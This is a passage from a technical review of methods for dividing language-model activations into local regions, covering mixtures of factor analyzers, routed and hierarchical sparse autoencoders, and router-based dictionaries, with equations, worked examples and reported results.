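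The reconstruction falls short of (2, 0) even though the point lies exactly on the component's line. The model attributes part of the displacement to noise because its prior favors factors near zero. *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers* (Tipping and Bishop, 1999) describes this shrinkage for a closely related model and shows how to undo it by rescaling the coordinates, which recovers (2, 0) here. Shafran and colleagues reconstruct from the shrunken coordinates, so their subspaces could probably achieve somewhat lower errors than they report.

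The table compares the MFA's assignment with the two rules for local PCA at three points on the horizontal axis.

| Point | Nearest centroid | Best line | MFA, with responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Component 2 | Component 1 | Component 1 (0.82) |
| (2.8, 0) | Component 2 | Component 1 | Component 2 (0.70) |
| (5, 0) | Component 2 | Component 1 | Component 1 (0.99) |

At (2.8, 0), the line of component 1 reconstructs the point perfectly, but the point is far out along that line and close to the other centroid. Tipping and Bishop explain the difference by splitting the squared Mahalanobis distance into two parts, for noise with the same variance σ² in every direction:

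$$\text{distance}^2 = E_{\text{in}}^2 + \frac{E_{\text{rec}}^2}{\sigma^2}$$

E_rec is the reconstruction error, the distance from the point to the plane. E_in measures how far the point lies from the centroid within the plane, relative to the component's spread there. The best-plane rule uses only E_rec.

The E_in term generally makes the regions of an MFA more compact than those of best-plane local PCA, but it does not guarantee that they are connected. The point (5, 0) is 2 from the second centroid but belongs almost entirely to component 1, whose region continues on the far side of component 2. A long component can therefore receive activations from both sides of a short one. In a good fit, few activations would lie on the far side, but anyone who treats a component as a neighbourhood should check for them.

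Tipping and Bishop measured how the change of rule affected reconstruction error. They fitted their mixture and best-plane local PCA to six small datasets, each from 100 random starts. Local PCA generally had the lower error, as expected of a method that minimises it. The clearest exception was a set of pipeline measurements that form several separate, smooth clusters. Local PCA often fitted planes across more than one cluster, and the mixture had a lower error on both training and test data. They also trained both methods, with 12 components of rank 4, on the left half of a photograph cut into 8-by-8-pixel blocks. The normalised error on the right half was 0.057 for the mixture, 0.062 for local PCA and 0.071 for a single PCA. Tipping and Bishop suggest that soft assignment reduces overfitting because neighbouring data also influence each plane, though they say that six datasets are too few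 for a firm conclusion.

In a language model, soft assignment may usually give one component almost all the weight, because the squared distance is a sum over thousands of coordinates and small differences accumulate. If two components have equal volumes and weights, and their squared distances differ by an average of 0.01 per coordinate, the total difference over 4,096 coordinates is 41, and the odds in favour of the closer component are nearly 800 million to one. This confidence is partly an artefact of assuming that noise is independent across coordinates. If activations vary in dozens of correlated directions and the component has only ten loadings, the MFA treats the remaining correlated differences as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

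### Avoiding large matrices

The density formula contains the inverse of C_k, a d × d matrix. For Llama-3.1-8B, with d = 4,096, inverting one such matrix takes on the order of 69 billion operations, and training would need a new inverse for every component after every update. Because C_k is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank R, the matrix inversion lemma gives a much cheaper form, and a similar identity gives the determinant:

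$$C_k^{-1} = \Psi^{-1} - \Psi^{-1}W_k\big(I_R + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k\big)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}$$

$$|C_k| = |\Psi|\cdot\big|I_R + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k\big|$$

Ψ is diagonal, so inverting it only requires taking the reciprocal of each diagonal entry. The other matrix to invert is R × R. At R = 10, building it takes about 400,000 multiplications and inverting it takes about a thousand.

This makes training possible, but the assignment still takes a lot of computation. To calculate exact responsibilities, the researcher has to project each activation onto every component's loadings, which takes about as much computation as the best-plane rule.

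The low rank also reduces the data needed. If each of 32,000 components had a full covariance matrix, the model would have almost 270 billion covariance parameters. If 100 million activations were divided evenly among the components, each would receive 3,125, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from so few points has no inverse, so the Gaussian has no proper density. An MFA avoids this by learning ten directions per component and estimating the noise from all the activations together.

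### Mixtures of probabilistic PCA

Tipping and Bishop's model is a mixture of probabilistic PCA. It has the same form as an MFA, but each component has a single noise variance σ_k², which applies to every coordinate:

$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \sigma_k^2 I$$

With this simpler noise, the best loadings for a component follow directly from PCA. Take the covariance matrix of the data, with each point weighted by its responsibility. Let U_k hold its R leading eigenvectors and let the diagonal matrix Λ_k hold their eigenvalues. Then

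$$W_k = U_k(\Lambda_k - \sigma_k^2 I)^{1/2}Q$$

where Q is any rotation, and σ_k² is the average of the remaining d − R eigenvalues. In the worked example, component 1 has eigenvalues 4.25 and 0.25. The formula gives a noise variance of 0.25 and a loading of length √4 = 2, as it should. Factor analysis has no such solution, so W and Ψ have to come from an iterative procedure.

The two noise models also behave differently when the coordinates change. Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by 100 would rescale that coordinate's noise and loadings in factor analysis but leave the structure otherwise unchanged, whereas PCA's leading direction would turn towards the enlarged coordinate. Rotating the whole space would simply rotate the planes found by PCA and its probabilistic version, but factor analysis might find different planes because its diagonal noise is tied to the original axes.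 The MFA's noise model is therefore a better choice when a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, but not when the individual axes have no significance.

Sharing the noise between components is a separate choice. Ghahramani and Hinton mention that each component could have its own Ψ, but then Ψ would no longer represent something like the noise of a common sensor. A component with its own Ψ can also shrink its noise variance towards zero if it covers a few nearly identical points, which raises their likelihood without limit. This problem could easily arise with language models, which produce tight clusters around single words.

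*One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) detects defects from a few example images by fitting local PCA to image patches and measuring how far a new patch lies from its local plane. It then turns the method into a probability model in three steps: penalising unusual coordinates within the plane, correcting for differences in spread and dimension between components, and assigning patches by likelihood instead of distance to the nearest centroid. None of these steps consistently improved detection, and giving each component its own noise variance made detection collapse. The probability model may be more useful for dividing up a language model's activations than for detecting defects, but the result is a reason not to assume that it improves on local PCA.

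The MFA gives every component the same noise, but the activations for a single word and for a broad theme probably scatter off their planes by different amounts. If a region scatters more than the shared noise allows, or varies in more than R directions, the MFA can raise its likelihood by splitting the region among several components. Likelihood is a reliable guide to the number of clusters only if one Gaussian can fit each cluster correctly, which is often not possible with a fixed rank and shared noise.

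### Fitting the mixture

Ghahramani and Hinton fit the model by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and updating the parameters:

1. For every data point and component, calculate the responsibility, the mean of the factors and their second moment. The second moment includes the uncertainty about the factors, so the algorithm does not treat the estimated coordinates as exact.
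2. Update each centroid and its loadings together by a weighted linear regression of the data on the factors, with the responsibilities as weights. Set each component's weight π_k to its average responsibility, and set each entry of Ψ to the average squared error that remains in that coordinate.

Writing z̃ for the factors with a 1 appended, the regression is

$$[\,W_k \;\; \mu_k\,] = \Big(\sum_i r_k(x_i)\, x_i\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde z \mid x_i, k]^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i r_k(x_i)\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde z \tilde z^\top \mid x_i, k]\Big)^{-1}$$

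The exact EM updates require inverting a matrix with only R + 1 rows. They need no learning rate and never lower the likelihood. Hinton, Dayan and Revow built the first mixture of factor analyzers with an algorithm that used an inner loop of gradient descent, which the exact EM updates made unnecessary.

Shafran and colleagues went back to gradient descent. The EM updates above sum over the whole dataset, whereas gradient descent can change the parameters after each small batch, which is more practical for 100 million activations. Xu and Jordan (1994) show that for Gaussian mixtures, an EM step is the gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by a matrix. Both methods can stop at a local maximum, so the starting point matters for both.

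### The large mixtures for Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on the residual streams of two models, at layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B. These layers are about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. At each layer they trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, all of rank 10, on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public text collection. They describe rank 10 as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping the computation manageable.

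Each mixture's centroids started at the cluster means from k-means on a random sample of 4 million activations. All components started with equal weights, every noise variance started at 1, and the loadings were drawn from a standard normal distribution. Gradient descent then minimised the average negative log-likelihood over all the parameters at once, so the centroids could move away from their k-means positions.

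The mixture with 32,000 components for Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.44 billion parameters.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings | 32,000 × 10 × 4,096 | 1,310,720,000 |
| Centroids | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131,072,000 |
| Component weights | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Shared noise variances | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 1,441,828,096 |

That is nearly a fifth as many parameters as the whole language model has, and the MFA describes only one layer. Almost all of the MFA's parameters are loadings, so its size grows in proportion to both its rank and its number of components.

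The researchers also compared three ways to choose the initial centroids, with all other settings the same. They counted the gradient steps until the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between iterations, then measured the distances between the learned centroids.

| Initial centroids | Steps to converge | Distance between centroids, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 143.76 ± 106.18 |
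| k-means | 28,008 | 108.26 ± 65.41 |
| Random numbers | 38,880 | 71.92 ± 10.33 |

k-means led to the best likelihood of the three, though Shafran and colleagues report this only in words. Starting from randomly chosen activations took about 7 per cent fewer steps and avoided the k-means run, which does not count towards the steps in the table, but it ended at a worse solution. Random numbers were slowest and often ended at poor solutions. The small standard deviation in that row may explain why. Points drawn independently from a Gaussian in thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so many of these centroids may never have moved far enough to settle in distinct regions.

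All three versions started from random loadings. None was initialized with PCA within each k-means cluster, a natural alternative that would have provided local directions immediately. With 4 million activations and 32,000 clusters, the average cluster has 125 points, enough to estimate ten directions roughly.

For the localization tests, which look for the part of an activation that carries a particular fact, Shafran and colleagues trained separate, much smaller MFAs only on activations from the task being tested. These MFAs had 25 to 250 components, with ranks from 10 to 50. The test results are therefore not direct evidence about the large mixtures.

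Choosing the number of components and the rank remains a matter of judgement. Ghahramani and Hinton suggest fitting several combinations and keeping the one with the highest likelihood on held-out data. In *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, Ghahramani and Beal present a Bayesian version that infers both the number of components and a separate rank for each. This would suit activations whose local dimension differs between regions. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) trained separate MFAs with ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on four models, from Gemma-3-1B to Gemma-3-27B, using the same rank for every component within a mixture. They also fitted a single factor analyzer to activations collected for one concept, such as animals or countries. A single analyzer is far smaller than a mixture, but the researcher has to know in advance which concept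 to look for.

Any MFA is also limited by its training data. Responsibilities always sum to one, so an activation unlike anything in the training text is still assigned to a component, even if none describes it well. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and note that adding components would not fix it. However, the total density p(x) can help detect such activations because it is low when no component fits. Tipping and Bishop list this measure of novelty among the advantages of a probability model over ordinary PCA.

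### The mixture as one large dictionary

Although an MFA consists of separate charts, Shafran and colleagues show that its reconstruction can take the same form as a global dictionary's. They place all the centroids and loadings side by side in one matrix A and collect the coefficients in one vector b(x):

$$x \approx A\,b(x), \qquad A = [\,\mu_1 \mid W_1 \mid \cdots \mid \mu_K \mid W_K\,]$$

$$b(x) = \big(r_1,\; r_1\hat z_1,\; \ldots,\; r_K,\; r_K\hat z_K\big)$$

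Each component contributes one column for its centroid and R columns for its loadings. The 32,000-component mixture therefore has 352,000 columns.

In the worked example, A has four columns: (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2). For the point (2, 0), the coefficients are 0.82, 0.77, 0.18 and 0. The second coefficient is component 1's coordinate multiplied by its responsibility, 0.94 × 0.82. The reconstruction is then

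$$0.77\,(2,0) + 0.18\,(3,0) \approx (2.08,\, 0)$$

This is slightly too far to the right, because component 2 contributes its centroid in proportion to its responsibility.

The result looks like the output of an SAE, but an MFA more tightly restricts which coefficients can be large. A TopK SAE can activate any k of its features together, whereas a loading in an MFA can have a substantial coefficient only if its component has a substantial responsibility. When one component has nearly all the responsibility, only its centroid and ten loadings are in use, so there is one possible set of active columns per component, or 32,000 in total. An SAE with 352,000 features and 11 active at a time has about 10⁵³ possible sets.

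The coefficients on the centroids are probabilities that sum to one, so the 0.82 and 0.18 in the example measure uncertainty about which component produced the point, not how much of each concept it contains. For this reason, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) objects to using MFA for activations that are sums of several concepts. An SAE can add the concepts together, but a mixture can only average between components or, like local PCA, have a separate component for each combination. On this view, an MFA is the special case of an additive model in which exactly one factor is active at a time.

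The two methods also respond differently to magnitude. If an activation moves twice as far from a TopK SAE's offset in the same direction, the same features remain active and their scores double. In the worked example, multiplying (2, 0) by 1.4 gives (2.8, 0) and moves the point from the MFA's component 1 to component 2, while multiplying it by 2.5 gives (5, 0) and moves it back to component 1. An MFA's centroids are positions in activation space, so a larger coefficient on a centroid does not mean a stronger concept.

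Finally, the SAE learns its encoder and decoder as separate matrices, whereas an MFA needs no separate encoder because Bayes' rule gives the responsibilities and coordinates from the centroids, loadings, weights and noise. This saves parameters, and the same assumptions about the data determine both the dictionary and the code.

Conversely, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a sparse dictionary as a mixture of very many subspaces built from a shared set of columns. In a standard MFA, each component instead has its own loadings, even if many regions vary in the same way.

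*Structuring Sparsity* tested how much the restriction to one component matters by comparing MFA with block-sparse featurizers, which can activate several subspaces at once. MFA explained only about 38 per cent of the variance of individual blocks, and its overall reconstruction levelled off at about 47 per cent. The test setting was built around additive structure, which favours the block-sparse method, so these figures do not show how MFA would perform where activations fall into separate regions. For future work, *Structuring Sparsity* suggests a probability model in which several factor analyzers contribute to the same activation, which could combine the two approaches.

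## Routed sparse autoencoders

A routed SAE divides a large dictionary among many small SAEs, called experts, and a learned function, the router, selects one or a few of them to run on each activation. This avoids the main computational burden of a mixture of factor analyzers, which has to compare each activation with every component's loadings before assigning it. Mudide and colleagues introduced the design as the Switch SAE to reduce the compute needed to train very wide dictionaries. They were not trying to build an atlas, and the regions their router creates differ from charts in several ways.

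### The Switch SAE step by step

The Switch SAE has N experts and M features in total, so each expert has M/N features. With 24,576 features and 16 experts, that is 1,536 each. Every expert has its own encoder matrix and decoder matrix. An activation x goes through four steps:

1. The router subtracts a learned offset b_router from x and multiplies the result by a matrix W_router with one row per expert. The softmax function turns the N resulting scores into positive probabilities that sum to one.
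2. The expert with the highest probability, i*, receives the activation. The other experts do not run.
3. The chosen expert encodes x minus the offset b_pre into k scores, as an ordinary TopK SAE would.
4. Its decoder turns those k scores into a vector. The Switch SAE multiplies this vector by the expert's probability and adds b_pre back.

In symbols,

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, p_i(x)$$

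$$E_i(u) = W_i^{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}\big(W_i^{\text{enc}}u\big), \qquad \hat x = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The multiplication by the probability is there so that the router can learn. A tiny change in the router's weights almost never changes which expert comes out on top, so the choice in step 2 provides no gradient. The multiplication makes the error depend smoothly on the router. Writing r for x − b_pre, p for the chosen expert's probability and E for its output, the derivative of the squared error is

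$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\lVert r - pE\rVert^2 = -2\,E\cdot(r - pE)$$

Suppose r is (3, 1), the expert outputs (3, 0), and the router assigns this expert a probability of 0.8. The scaled output is (2.4, 0), which leaves an error of (0.6, 1). The derivative of the squared error with respect to the probability is −3.6, so training raises the probability.

The gradient shows whether the chosen expert's output was too short or too long, but not whether another expert would have done better. If the expert's output were (3.75, 0), the scaled output would be (3, 0) and the derivative would be zero, even though the squared error would still be 1. Another expert might have reproduced (3, 1) exactly, but it never ran. Best-plane local PCA compares the alternatives for every activation, which is why it takes so much computation.

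The router's probability also works differently from a responsibility. When an MFA gives two components responsibilities of 0.6 and 0.4, its reconstruction blends both. A Switch SAE with the same two probabilities multiplies the first expert's output by 0.6 and doesn't use the second, so the first expert has to learn larger outputs to compensate.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a load-balancing term:

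$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\, N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here f_i is the share of activations in the batch that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. Mudide and colleagues set α to 3. Without this term, an expert that does slightly better at the start may receive more activations, improve faster and eventually receive almost all of them. The sum multiplied by N equals 1 when all experts receive equal shares, and N when the router sends every activation to one expert with probability 1. Since f_i counts discrete choices, the gradient acts only through P_i, and it lowers the probabilities of the experts with the largest shares the most.

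### How much computation routing saves

A dense SAE, one with no router, uses its whole encoder and decoder for every activation, or 2Md parameters. A Switch SAE uses the router and one expert:

$$\text{active parameters} = dN + \frac{2Md}{N}$$

For GPT-2 small, with d = 768 and M = 24,576, the count depends on the number of experts as follows.

| Design | Features in one expert | Router parameters | Expert parameters used | Total used |
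|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense SAE | 24,576 | 0 | 37,748,736 | 37,748,736 |
| 16 experts | 1,536 | 12,288 | 2,359,296 | 2,371,584 |
| 64 experts | 384 | 49,152 | 589,824 | 638,976 |
| 256 experts | 96 | 196,608 | 147,456 | 344,064 |

Sixteen experts thus cut the active parameters from about 37.7 million to about 2.4 million. Adding more experts lowers the count further until N = √(2M), about 222 experts here. Beyond that, the count rises because the router grows by more than each expert shrinks.

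These figures include decoder multiplications for all M scores, even the zeros, but an efficient implementation adds up only the k active columns. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore counts Md multiplications for encoding and only kd for decoding. With k = 64, the dense SAE then needs about 18.9 million multiplications and the 16-expert version about 1.24 million, still a fifteenfold reduction. Routing does not reduce storage, however, because the next activation may need any of the experts, so all their parameters must remain available.

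An SAE can save computation without assigning activations to regions. *Kronecker Factorization* presents KronSAE, which has no router. Its encoder computes a small number of scores and combines them in pairs to produce a larger number of features. For example, 768 groups with 4 scores on one side and 8 on the other give 768 × 32 = 24,576 features from only 9,216 projections. The encoder then needs about 7.1 million multiplications instead of 18.9 million, plus a small amount of computation to combine the scores. In most of the settings tested, this design cut computation substantially with little change in explained variance.

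### How the regions differ from charts

Each chart has its own centroid, but the experts of a Switch SAE all share the offset b_pre. If the mean of the activations in one region is 10 units from that offset, a chart can use this mean as its centroid and its coordinates for the variation around it. An expert has to represent the 10-unit displacement with its features. One feature can point towards the region's mean and be active for every activation there, but it takes up one of the k active features. This matters little at k = 32, but at k = 1 it leaves no feature for the variation. Separate offsets would add only 12,288 parameters to a Switch SAE with 16 experts.

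The balancing loss creates a second mismatch. Clusters in the early and middle layers follow individual words, as Osman and colleagues found, and words differ enormously in frequency. An MFA can fit such data with unequal weights π_k. A Switch SAE pays a penalty for doing the same. Suppose the activations fall into four regions that hold 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of them. If each of four experts takes one region with full confidence, the balancing term before multiplication by α is

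$$4\,(0.7^2 + 3\times 0.1^2) = 2.08$$

instead of 1. Training can lower this by splitting the large region between experts or by giving parts of it to experts that also handle a small one. How far it goes depends on the scale of the activations, because the reconstruction error is in squared activation units and the balancing term has no units.

A softer balancing method would not remove this problem. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a "loss-free" alternative that language-model developers use when they worry that the balancing loss interferes with the main task. This method adds a bias to each expert's score before experts are selected and adjusts the bias according to that expert's recent traffic. This removes the balancing term from the loss, but the target is still equal traffic.

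Equal traffic and specialisation can coexist on suitable data, though. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that one can construct equal-sized groups of tokens, and a router that separates them, even when the experts are strongly specialised. The argument is that balancing limits the amount of work each expert does, while specialisation concerns the kind of work. This existence result gives no reason to expect that natural regions have equal sizes. With thousands of small clusters and only 16 experts, the router could still balance the load by assigning many clusters to each expert, but an expert that covers unrelated clusters is not much like a chart.

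The router also restricts each region to a cone with its tip at b_router, because its scores are linear in x − b_router. Scaling that difference by any positive number scales every score equally, so the same expert still scores highest. Each cone is in one piece, which is an advantage over the regions of best-plane local PCA, but it extends outwards without limit. Two clusters in the same direction from b_router therefore always go to the same expert, even if their distances differ. In the earlier two-component example, the MFA assigned the points (2, 0), (2.8, 0) and (5, 0) to components 1, 2 and 1. A linear router with its offset at the origin would have to send all three to one expert.

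The experts also don't overlap as the charts of a geometric atlas do. *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (2026) treats an encoder as the map that gives a chart's coordinates, so an activation where two charts overlap would have a code from each. A Switch SAE encodes each activation with only one expert, and its loss has no term to keep neighbouring experts consistent near their border.

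These differences reflect the purpose of the router. If the aim is to save computation, equal traffic is useful because experts of equal size then receive similar amounts of training data, and none delays the others when they run on separate processors. The position of the borders matters little as long as each expert reconstructs its share well. If the aim is to describe geometry, the sizes and dimensions of the regions have to be discovered, and the borders should fall where one local approximation stops fitting and another starts. A Switch SAE could therefore achieve its full computational saving even if its borders correspond to nothing of interest in the language model.

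### Several experts at once

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, found that the experts of a Switch SAE often learn the same features. Their alternative, the Scale SAE, runs e experts on each activation, where e is at least 2. The router computes probabilities as before and selects the set T of the e most probable experts. Each of these scores all its features, and a single TopK keeps the k largest scores across the whole set. The reconstruction is

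$$\hat x = \sum_{i\in T} p_i(x)\, W_i^{\text{dec}} z_i$$

where z_i holds the scores that expert i has left after the TopK. This formula contains no offset, so it gives the experts neither a shared anchor nor separate ones.

The single TopK lets the number of features per expert vary. Suppose k is 3, expert A's highest scores are 9, 7 and 1, and expert B's are 8, 3 and 2. The Scale SAE keeps 9, 8 and 7, so A supplies two features and B one. But it selects these features before multiplying their scores by the expert probabilities. If A has probability 0.1 and B has 0.6, and the decoder columns all have length one, the three features contribute vectors of length 0.9, 4.8 and 0.7. B's second feature, with a score of 3, was not selected, although it would have contributed a vector of length 1.8, more than either of A's. Training can only partly correct for this by changing the scale of each encoder,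 because the probabilities vary from one activation to the next.

The experiments used layer 8 of GPT-2, with 24,576 features in all. Xu and colleagues chose the number of active experts so that each activation always had 768 candidate features, the same as in a Switch SAE with 32 experts.

| Design | Experts | Active at once | Features per expert | Possible sets of active experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
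| Switch SAE | 32 | 1 | 768 | 32 |
| Scale SAE | 64 | 2 | 384 | 2,016 |
| Scale SAE | 128 | 4 | 192 | 10.7 million |
| Scale SAE | 256 | 8 | 96 | About 410 trillion |

The computation is not quite equal, because more experts need a larger router. With 256 experts, about 14 per cent more parameters are active than in the Switch SAE.

The last column shows why running several experts makes the design more like a global dictionary. In a Switch SAE, two features can be active together only if they belong to the same expert, whereas in a Scale SAE almost any pair can be, provided that the router selects both experts. An activation that combines a date, a sentiment and a topic could use a different expert for each, so a Scale SAE doesn't need a separate expert for every combination. If all the experts ran on every activation, the k active features would be chosen from the whole dictionary, and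 only the probability weights would distinguish the model from an ordinary TopK SAE. Xu and colleagues call their model an intermediate between a single-expert SAE and a dense one.

When the router chooses a set of experts, an activation no longer has a simple chart number. With 410 trillion possible sets, many will occur only once in any sample, so researchers cannot label a region by reading the tokens assigned to it. They can still label each expert separately, but each expert then describes only part of an activation, much like a group of features in a global dictionary.

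Most of the benefit of activating more experts seems to come from going from one to two. In the ablations by Xu and colleagues, versions with one active expert trained unstably and had high errors, while versions with more than two did only slightly better than those with two. This may be because activations often combine concepts that a single expert cannot cover. It could also be a training problem specific to choosing one expert, since a router with two active experts receives a gradient from both.

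The Scale SAE has a second component, feature scaling. For each expert, it takes the average of the encoder's rows, which are the vectors that compute the feature scores, and increases every row's deviation from that average:

$$\widehat W_i^{\text{enc}} = \overline W_i^{\text{enc}} + (1+\omega)\big(W_i^{\text{enc}} - \overline W_i^{\text{enc}}\big)$$

For instance, the rows (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have the average (1, 0). With ω = 1, they become (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), and the cosine similarity between them falls from 0.92 to 0.72. The two features then respond to more distinct inputs. The scaling factor ω is learned, and it always settled at a positive value, which was larger when more experts were active.

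Feature scaling does not let the SAE represent anything new. Every encoder entry is already trainable, so ordinary training with ω fixed at zero could reach the same rows. Any benefit must therefore come from how scaling affects training, perhaps because the differences between rows receive larger gradients than their average does.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) routes between layers instead of regions. Its router selects one layer's activation and passes it to a single shared SAE.

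### Features that open their own dictionaries

Hierarchical SAEs use a top-level SAE instead of a separate router. It activates a few broad features, and each of these switches on its own small dictionary. In the H-SAE from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), each small dictionary works in a low-dimensional subspace and adds one finer feature to its parent feature. For example, if the parent feature represented "animal", the finer feature could represent the kind of animal.

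A parent with its small dictionary is closer to a chart than a Switch SAE expert is, because the parent's direction anchors the region and the dictionary describes variation within it. But the parent's score varies, so the anchor can lie anywhere along a line instead of staying at a fixed point like a centroid. Several parents can also be active at once, which makes the model additive, like the block-sparse featurizers that *Structuring Sparsity* compared with MFA.

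The computation also differs because the top-level SAE does the routing, and it must score all its features for every activation. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics* shows that this top level accounts for most of the computation when few parents are active and the subspaces are small. The hierarchy therefore adds detail with little extra compute, but it does not reduce the compute that the top-level dictionary needs.

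Later designs vary what the parent controls. The HiSAE in *Digging Deeper* (2026) lets several finer features be active under each parent and gives each small encoder the full input. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes two others. HSAE learns several levels together and maintains links between parents and children, while Tree SAE requires a parent to be active before its children can be and builds up the reconstruction level by level. All three use the gate to organise concepts from general to specific, and none requires each activation to belong to exactly one region.

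### Dictionaries with different sparsity

Li and Sarwate suspected that a language model's embeddings form a stratified space, a union of pieces that can have different dimensions. They gave each expert a different level of complexity because a router that sends activations to equally complex experts would not reveal these differences in dimension.

Each of the seven experts has a dictionary of 32 directions, and they use 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of these at a time, respectively. Each expert can therefore represent a subspace of at most 32 dimensions, which is small compared with the dimension of the embeddings. This makes an expert similar to a low-rank chart, although it too has no centroid. The expert that uses all 32 directions is not sparse and amounts to an ordinary linear subspace.

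The router, or gating network, works like the attention mechanism in a language model. It projects an embedding x to a shorter query vector q and compares it with a learned key k_e for each expert:

$$q = W_q x, \qquad w_e = \text{softmax}_e\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_e}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)$$

Q is the length of the query. The weights w_e sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of all seven experts' outputs. Because every expert contributes, this model saves no computation. In low-dimensional regions, the weights are meant to favour the experts with few active directions.

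Li and Sarwate drew their texts from six collections: long film reviews from IMDB, shorter ones from Rotten Tomatoes, Amazon product reviews, sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, tweets, and news articles. They trained the model for 100 epochs on the embeddings from each language model. For each of the five strata, the table gives the dimension, which is the number of principal components needed to explain 75 per cent of the variance, and the average sparsity level, which is the number of directions the experts use, weighted by the router.

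| Stratum | RoBERTa: dimension / sparsity level | Llama-3.2-1B: dimension / sparsity level | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: dimension / sparsity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 / 20.7 | 2 / 18.4 | 4 / 21.0 |
| 1 | 11 / 20.2 | 16 / 18.6 | 9 / 17.0 |
| 2 | 10 / 19.7 | 4 / 11.7 | 3 / 21.3 |
| 3 | 13 / 20.5 | 16 / 19.1 | 12 / 20.4 |
| 4 | 5 / 19.5 | 13 / 17.1 | 8 / 22.9 |

Li and Sarwate take the variation in both measures as support for their hypothesis. If the design works as intended, the two measures should also agree, but they do so only in part, so the router does not reliably match simple regions with simple experts. In RoBERTa, both measures rank the five strata in the same order, but the sparsity levels are all close to 20, which is what a router would produce by giving all seven experts equal weight. In Llama, strata 0 and 1 have dimensions of 2 and 16 but almost the same sparsity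 level. In the DeepSeek model, the stratum with the lowest dimension has the second-highest sparsity level.

Texts from similar collections tended to share a stratum, and the separation looked clearer in the two larger models than in RoBERTa. The collections differ in length as well as subject, so the router could be separating long texts from short ones. The experiment also did not include a single global dictionary for comparison, so it does not show whether the division into strata improved reconstruction. The design may be the most useful part, because it lets local complexity vary, unlike the Switch SAE or an MFA with a uniform rank.

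### Regions from outside the autoencoder

A learned router makes it hard to tell whether a good result comes from dividing the activations or from the particular division. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) avoids this problem by assigning activations according to known labels. It compared four 256-feature SAEs, one for each semantic domain, with single SAEs of 1,024 and 256 features. Each domain had only about 50 samples, far too few to train an SAE with about two million weights, so the experiment is more informative for its design than for its results.

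A mixture-of-experts language model already contains a router, which sends each token through only a few of many expert networks. The model then adds up their outputs. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, used the router of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. Their NR-SAE gives each expert its own dictionary of 512 features. When an expert runs, its dictionary uses up to four features to reconstruct the expert's output. A token therefore has 4,096 candidate features, out of 65,536 in total, and uses at most 32.

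These dictionaries describe the expert networks' separate outputs before the model adds them together, rather than the residual stream. Each token has eight such outputs, and each output belongs to exactly one dictionary. The assignment of outputs to dictionaries is part of the language model's own computation, whereas researchers add the router of a Switch SAE afterwards.

Bistras and Johnson compared NR-SAE with three other layouts that also allow up to 32 active features per token. Two choose a dictionary by the expert network's rank (1 to 8) in the router's ordering for that token, regardless of which network it is. The third has the same structure as NR-SAE but shuffles the pairing of networks and dictionaries for every text sequence. The researchers trained all four at block 15 of the model on ten million tokens, with three random seeds. They also trained a version of each as a transcoder,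 which predicts an expert network's output from its input rather than from the output itself. The table gives the fraction of variance explained.

| Layout | Features stored | Candidates per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By rank, narrow dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
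| Shuffled | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

NR-SAE came first in both tasks with every seed. Its lead over the wide dictionaries is the most informative, because the wide dictionaries store as many features and can choose from sixteen times as many for each token. The shuffled layout's very low prediction score is less surprising, because all eight expert networks receive the same input, so nothing in the input indicates which network's output a shuffled dictionary should predict.

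Part of the advantage follows from Gemma's architecture. Each expert network produces its output from 704 internal values, so its output lies in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the full 2,816. A dictionary for one network has to cover only that subspace. Bistras and Johnson point this out but did not measure how much of the advantage it explains. They also note that ten million tokens is a short training run, and that the wide dictionaries might catch up with more training or with settings chosen for them. They already knew the results of NR-SAE when they planned the comparison.

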